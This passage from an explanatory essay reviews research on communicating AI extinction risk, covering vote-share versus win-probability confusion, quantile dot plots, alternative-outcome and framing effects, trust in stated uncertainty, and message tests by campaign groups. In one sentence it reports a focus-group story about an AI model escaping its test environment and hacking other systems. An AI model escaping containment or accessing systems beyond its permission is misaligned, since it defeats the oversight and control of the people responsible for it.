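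*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested both formats on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Participants read about an invented US Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. The researchers randomly showed them that candidate's expected share of the vote, the chance of winning, or both. They calculated that a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

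| Average answer | People who saw "55% of the vote" | People who saw "87% chance of winning" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

Election forecasts that gave either a candidate's chance of winning or their vote share helped readers estimate that figure but misled them about the other. Readers who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, while those who saw the vote share thought the race was close to a coin flip. Even readers who had just read that the chance of winning was 87% estimated it about 17 points lower on average.

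Some people apparently confused a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's share of the vote. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost exactly that number as the vote share. Only 0.6% of those who saw the vote share instead gave an answer that close to the chance of winning. Of all participants, 38% gave the same number for both quantities, but that figure overstates the confusion because it includes the 17% who answered 50% to both, which is sensible for a tied race.

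The two formats weren't quite equivalent. Half of the people who saw the vote share without the win probability also saw a margin of error of two points either way. Taken literally, 55% plus or minus two points makes victory almost certain, rather than 87% likely. But the margin of error had no effect on people's answers, so they probably weren't making that calculation.

Nobody has reported how many people make the same kind of mistake with p(doom). A reader could take "a 10% chance of extinction" to mean that a tenth of humanity will die, or that a tenth of experts expect extinction. Confusion is more likely when a forecast contains two percentages, like AIRO's 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Experts can make such mistakes too, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it reported an expected share of panellists as a probability.

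Westwood and colleagues also ran a game to test whether forecasts affect voting. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them on a team for each of five rounds. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. They could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised their team's chance of winning. Before deciding, they saw randomly chosen figures for their team's chance of winning and share of the vote.

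In the game, people voted less when the chance of winning was farther from 50%. Moving it 20 points away, to 70% for example, reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.1. Moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9 points. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it ranged only from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to detect. Every player saw both numbers, so the game doesn't show how people would behave if they saw only one.

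Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that the game wasn't a real election. It is even less like a decision about AI, because a vote is most likely to matter when the sides are close, while a safety measure can be worth taking whether the risk is 2% or 50%. Still, the players seemed to treat the probability as a rough sign of whether their effort could matter, without calculating the chance that their vote would be decisive. Someone who hears a p(doom) of 1% or 99% might do the same and conclude too quickly that there is nothing useful to do.

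### Forecasts of ice and buses

The margin of error may have made no difference because participants had no use for it. People seem to use information about uncertainty better when they have to make a decision that depends on it.

Suppose that salting a town's roads is worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. The town can't tell from a forecast low of 1°C whether to salt, but it can from "a 30% chance of freezing." A town where accidents cost more could apply a lower threshold to the same forecast. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, likewise suggest that probabilities could help people with different tolerances for risk.

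Joslyn and LeClerc later found that people who received information about uncertainty made more economically sensible decisions than those who received only the weather forecast. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) describe these results in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, along with a similar one from an experiment in which people acted as a city administrator making decisions about bad weather. The researchers then tested whether the way an app displays uncertainty affects when people decide to leave for a bus.

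One of their displays was a quantile dot plot, which divides a forecast into dots that each stand for the same probability. With 50 dots, each stands for 2%, so six dots to the left of the eight-minute mark mean a 12% chance that the bus will come within eight minutes. Readers can work this out by counting, whereas a smooth curve requires them to compare areas. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) had found that people's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times as much with curves as with dots.

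Fernandes and colleagues analysed 408 people's decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. Most participants made 40 decisions. They earned coins for time spent at home or at their destination, lost coins for time spent waiting, and received a cash bonus based on their coins. The researchers scored each decision by its expected earnings as a share of the best possible. By the last round, people shown 50 dots scored 97% on average, 5 percentage points more than people shown only a predicted arrival time (95% confidence interval 2 to 8 points). The 50-dot group's decisions were also more consistent.

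People who read a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of arriving did nearly as well as people shown 20 dots, but those given the time for an 85% chance did little better than people with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that a single probability is too inflexible, because the best level of caution depends on what someone would lose by missing the bus. This supports giving decision-makers more of a distribution when they have different amounts to lose.

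The size of the benefit is unlikely to carry over to AI. People using the best displays improved by about 5 points during the experiment, in which they saw the result of every choice. The forecasts also came from a model fitted to real bus data, and no comparable data exist for AI catastrophe.

Dots could still make a forecast easier to read. Maya could draw her table with 20 of them:

- two for extinction
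- three for a lasting loss of human control
- nine for mixed outcomes
- six for a very good future

A reader could count five dots for existential catastrophe without adding percentages. Very small risks would be harder to draw, since the superforecasters' 0.38% would be less than one dot in 100, or about four in 1,000. The dots also wouldn't show how firmly Maya holds her estimates. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) note that forecasts often involve more than one type of uncertainty, and a chart that shows one type can leave out another.

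### How alternatives affect the same probability

Readers can understand every number in a table and still find one more or less worrying because of the others. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 24% chance of winning. In one version, the five other players held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one rival held 52 and the rest held very few.

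When people described their chances in words, on a scale from "impossible" to "certain", they felt more likely to win if the other tickets were spread out. The same happened with other events. The effect size in the last column is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers varied.

| Event and its probability | Spread-out alternatives | One strong alternative | Effect size |
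|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the raffle, 24% | 6.1 out of 10 | 5.3 out of 10 | 0.42 |
| Drawing a chocolate-chip cookie from a jar, 22% | 4.2 out of 10 | 3.1 out of 10 | 0.64 |
| Concern that a hurricane will hit your town, 27% | 7.0 out of 9 | 6.1 out of 9 | 0.57 |

The raffle and cookie studies each had 192 participants, half of whom gave percentages instead of words. Their percentages hardly differed between the two versions, so the effect doesn't seem to come from bad arithmetic. But the evidence that the effect differs between words and percentages is weaker than this suggests, because the difference between the two scales was statistically significant for the cookies but not for the raffle.

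The 152 people in the hurricane study saw a map with the probabilities printed on it. One version showed a 70% chance of a hit on a single neighbouring stretch of coast, and the other split most of that 70% among several smaller stretches. People were more concerned when they saw the second version, but no more inclined to evacuate.

The effect did influence a choice about real money. Eighty people could enter one of two raffles for $20, each with 25 places. In one raffle, a single man held seven of the places. The chance of winning was the same in both, but 65% chose the raffle without him.

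Windschitl and Wells think that people form a gut feeling about how likely an outcome is by comparing it with its strongest alternative, not with all the alternatives combined. *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (2001) reports three further experiments that replicated the effect of alternatives on gut feelings. In a later study, where people judged probabilities from their memory of past events, the alternatives affected their percentages as well as their feelings.

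Suppose Maya reports her 10% for extinction in one of these ways:

- 10% extinction and 90% a good future
- 10% extinction and six different good futures with a 15% chance each

The most likely alternative is nine times as likely as extinction in the first version, but only one and a half times as likely in the second. If the alternative-outcomes effect applies, extinction will feel more likely in the second version, even to readers who remember that its probability is 10% in both.

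The number of rows matters less than the probability of the largest one. If one of the six good futures had a 65% chance and the other five had 5% each, extinction should feel less likely than it does beside six equally likely ones, because readers could still compare it with a much more likely outcome. The content of the rows matters too. If Maya replaced some of the good futures with wars or dictatorships, readers would have a sound reason to worry more, unrelated to this effect.

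This prediction goes beyond the evidence. In the raffle, cookie and hurricane studies, the outcome people judged was the most likely one when the alternatives were spread out. In Maya's second version, extinction is still the least likely of seven outcomes, so the effect might be smaller or absent. But those studies also used known probabilities. Windschitl and Wells expected the effect to be stronger where people don't have these to limit the influence of their feelings, as with AI.

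The effect is easy to confuse with partition dependence, which concerns probabilities people estimate themselves. Partition dependence tends to work in the opposite direction, with estimates for a given outcome usually falling as the list of alternatives gets longer.

Maya might reduce the effect by printing "survival: 90%" above the six good futures, so that readers again compare extinction with a single, much more likely outcome. People who saw the divided hurricane map could have added up the neighbouring probabilities themselves, but their answers suggest that many didn't. Researchers could test this by randomly showing people Maya's first version, her second version, or the second version with the total added, then asking them to recall the probability of extinction and rate how likely it feels.

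## How does framing affect trust and support for action?

Readers who understand Maya's forecast may still distrust her, or believe her and do nothing. If she gives only a number, "10%" may look falsely precise and make her less credible. But if she also describes the good outcomes she expects, people may stop taking the warning seriously.

### Admitting uncertainty

Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that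 there was some uncertainty and that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

| Average rating out of 7 | Estimate alone | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with a range could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range and 0.21 with the verbal statement. The verbal statement may have reduced trust more because it gave no limit on the error, whereas the range for unemployment showed an error of about 5% either way.

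Wide ranges didn't necessarily do more harm. In the third experiment, a news item said unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, which makes it about as wide as Maya's 2% to 30%, yet adding it didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. Readers who saw only the range trusted it about half a point less. Maya would therefore probably do better to say "10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%" than to give the range alone. The evidence is somewhat mixed, though, because "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust, even though it gives the same range.

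The researchers then showed some readers of a live article on the BBC News website an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made no detectable difference to trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

All of these figures described the past or present, whereas p(doom) is a forecast. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*) told 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of deaths per day over the past week or the number a model predicted for the next week. Adding a range had no detectable effect on trust in either case, even though the forecast of 591 deaths came with a range from 371 to 1,081. A vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number, but not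 in its source. In another study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation rate by 0.15 points out of 7, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.26.

Other researchers have found larger effects in both directions. Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Lauren Howe and colleagues found the opposite for climate forecasts in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). They showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise by about four feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case, and others read both a worst case of seven feet and a best case of one foot.

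De Witte (2019), in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, reports that giving the best and worst cases along with the estimate raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving the estimate alone. Adding only the worst case produced no such gain. Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. When this warning accompanied the range, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the estimate.

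Geoffrey Hinton made an admission of this second kind when he told the BBC that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible p(doom), just after calling 10% reasonable. If people react to AI forecasts as they did to climate forecasts, they may trust him somewhat less for saying so. But this uncertainty is important to his view, and leaving it out would make the 10% seem better grounded than he thinks it is. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people can reasonably trust a number less once they learn it is uncertain.

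*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of this research, concludes that "technical" uncertainty, such as the error in a measurement or model, usually has a positive or neutral effect on credibility. Much of the uncertainty in a p(doom) is of other kinds, including disagreement among experts. The review suggests that recommending precautions may sometimes help in such cases. In a Canadian study about an invented microbe in tap water, people trusted the government marginally more when it described a potential risk and recommended precautions.

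### A 10% chance of extinction or a 90% chance of survival

Maya could also describe the same risk as "a 90% chance of survival". In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Saving 200 out of 600 means 400 die, so both groups had the same options. But 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. Researchers repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants for a 2014 study, and the effect was about half as large.

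Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. People tend to avoid risks when they could secure a gain and take risks when they could escape a loss. Bostrom's case for superintelligence resembles the second version of the disease problem because it treats the eventual death of everyone alive today as the alternative. Someone who accepts that description faces a certain loss and may be more willing to gamble, while someone who thinks of a pause as keeping eight billion people safe may prefer not to.

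Maya is describing a single risk, so a closer comparison is a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments by Barbara McNeil and colleagues. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living for five years than radiation, but 10% died during the operation or soon after it. When the researchers gave all the figures as survival rates, including 90% for the operation, 18% of participants preferred radiation. When they gave the same figures as death rates, 44% did, and doctors were affected as much as patients.

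"A 90% chance of survival" might similarly make superintelligence sound more acceptable than "a 10% chance of extinction". The wording can also convey information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was previously empty, so someone who hears "a 90% chance of survival" could reasonably guess that the speaker had once expected worse.

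Unlike with surgery, "survival" here also sounds better than what Maya expects, because her 90% includes the 15% she assigns to a lasting loss of control. She could avoid this by giving both figures and mentioning the 15%.

### Fear and the means to act

Frightening messages generally work, at least a little. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when a message also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear messages backfired.

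A 1965 Yale experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues shows how much practical details can matter. Students read a pamphlet that described the dangers of tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated. Some also received a campus map and help planning when to go. About 28% of the students who received this help got vaccinated, compared with 3% of the others. A more frightening pamphlet strengthened students' intentions to get vaccinated but didn't increase the number who did. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 30 students.

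People who hear a p(doom) can't go to a clinic for protection, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet gave frightened readers little to act on. The research on fear suggests that Maya should follow her 10% with a policy that people could support and a reason to think it would work. The effect might be smaller than in the health studies, because a tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, while one letter to a politician hardly changes anyone's risk from AI.

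### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each person to see either five headlines on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks, or benefits) or no headlines.

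Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

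This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about present harms. The critics also worry about how governments and funders divide their time and money, which the experiments didn't measure. A legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, even if voters still care about both.

### Which warnings lead people to act?

A message can increase concern without leading anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. The jobs theme ranked first overall and existential risk ranked last.

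This method ranks the messages only against each other, so an extinction message could come last and still persuade more people than no message would. The researchers also relied on participants' own judgements of what would move them to act, and didn't observe what they did.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death. But messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the same test, so that reluctance alone probably doesn't explain it. The results fit better with another of their explanations, that people struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. If that explanation is right, Maya's story about banks, the power grid and the army might hold people's attention better than her 10% figure.

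A randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026 produced a similar ranking. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, while job losses scored 58 and environmental harms scored 100. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares the themes with each other, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial also measured behaviour, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

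Campaigners can also combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and finally turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show that this order works better than another, but the order gives listeners something familiar to compare a catastrophe with.

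Wording seems to affect the size of the majority that supports regulation more than whether a majority supports it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. The 59% was for national-security testing of the most capable models, so the questions may have differed in the policy they described as well as in wording.

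### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

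| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence in that estimate, out of 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was only one step among the seven ranges people could choose from, and the mean rose much less. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

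These people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting mean of 50.5% was far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 on a similar question, although only the Harvard question assumed unimpeded development. About half of the 180 people in the room completed both surveys. Another 40 completed only the first, some of whom may have left early because they weren't convinced.

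The study also had no control group, so some or all of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice or wanting to agree with the speaker, rather than from the arguments. The rise in confidence is particularly hard to interpret, because an hour of discussion can make people feel surer of an estimate without making them less likely to change it, and a good speaker for the other side might have moved them back the next day.

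Counterarguments had a much stronger effect in a small poll of Americans. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people gave their p(doom), read an argument that AI is dangerous, and gave their p(doom) again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. After reading them, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

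The organisers didn't randomly assign people to the two rounds, and many of the answers were probably noise. As a check, they included a supposed argument for AI risk whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

### A bare number or a balanced forecast

As with comprehension, no published experiment appears to have tested how the form of an AI forecast affects trust or support for a policy. Nobody seems to have compared:

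- "10%" with "10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%"
- "a 10% chance of extinction" with "a 90% chance of survival"
- a p(doom) with a full outcome distribution
- a p(doom) alone with the same number followed by a proposed policy

Experiments on other subjects give only limited support to the worry that a bare number is less credible. Readers usually trusted a plain estimate about as much as one with a range, and only Howe and her colleagues found that a range clearly increased trust. But most of those readers saw official statistics or scientific predictions, and had little reason to suspect that someone had guessed. Many critics of Hubinger's "more than 10%" objected to its lack of supporting data or suspected his company's motives, and adding "5% to 30%" would not have addressed either complaint. The best reason for Maya to give a range is that it tells people more, and the evidence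 suggests that she would lose little trust by giving one.

A bare number can also weaken a warning. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. The argument was that experts gave substantial credence to extinction, with 5% as an example. The median respondent's initial estimate was 11%, and one commenter suggested that people may have moved towards the lower number they had just read.

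The first round of that poll gives some support to the worry that mentioning good outcomes weakens a warning, but the climate experiment suggests the opposite. Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people who read both the best and worst cases considered sea-level rise a more serious problem than those who read only the estimate. However, the best case in that experiment was still a one-foot rise, which nobody would want, whereas Maya's best case is a very good future that some people might think worth the risk.

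How Maya presents the good outcomes may matter too. In a 1999 review of persuasion experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that mention and answer opposing arguments tend to be slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that mention them without answering tend to be slightly less persuasive. The poll gave counterarguments without replies, while Soares could answer each of Kestin's. Maya could likewise say that she gives a very good future a 30% chance, then explain why she doesn't think that justifies a 10% risk of extinction.

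Her full table might alarm people more than her p(doom) does, because it includes the 15% for a lasting loss of control. If the 30% for a very good future makes some readers less willing to support a ban, they may have understood her forecast and decided that the benefits are worth the risk, so the communication hasn't necessarily failed. An adviser helping a government choose between a ban and superintelligence would have to include the 30%, though a campaigner for a ban would have a reason to leave it out.
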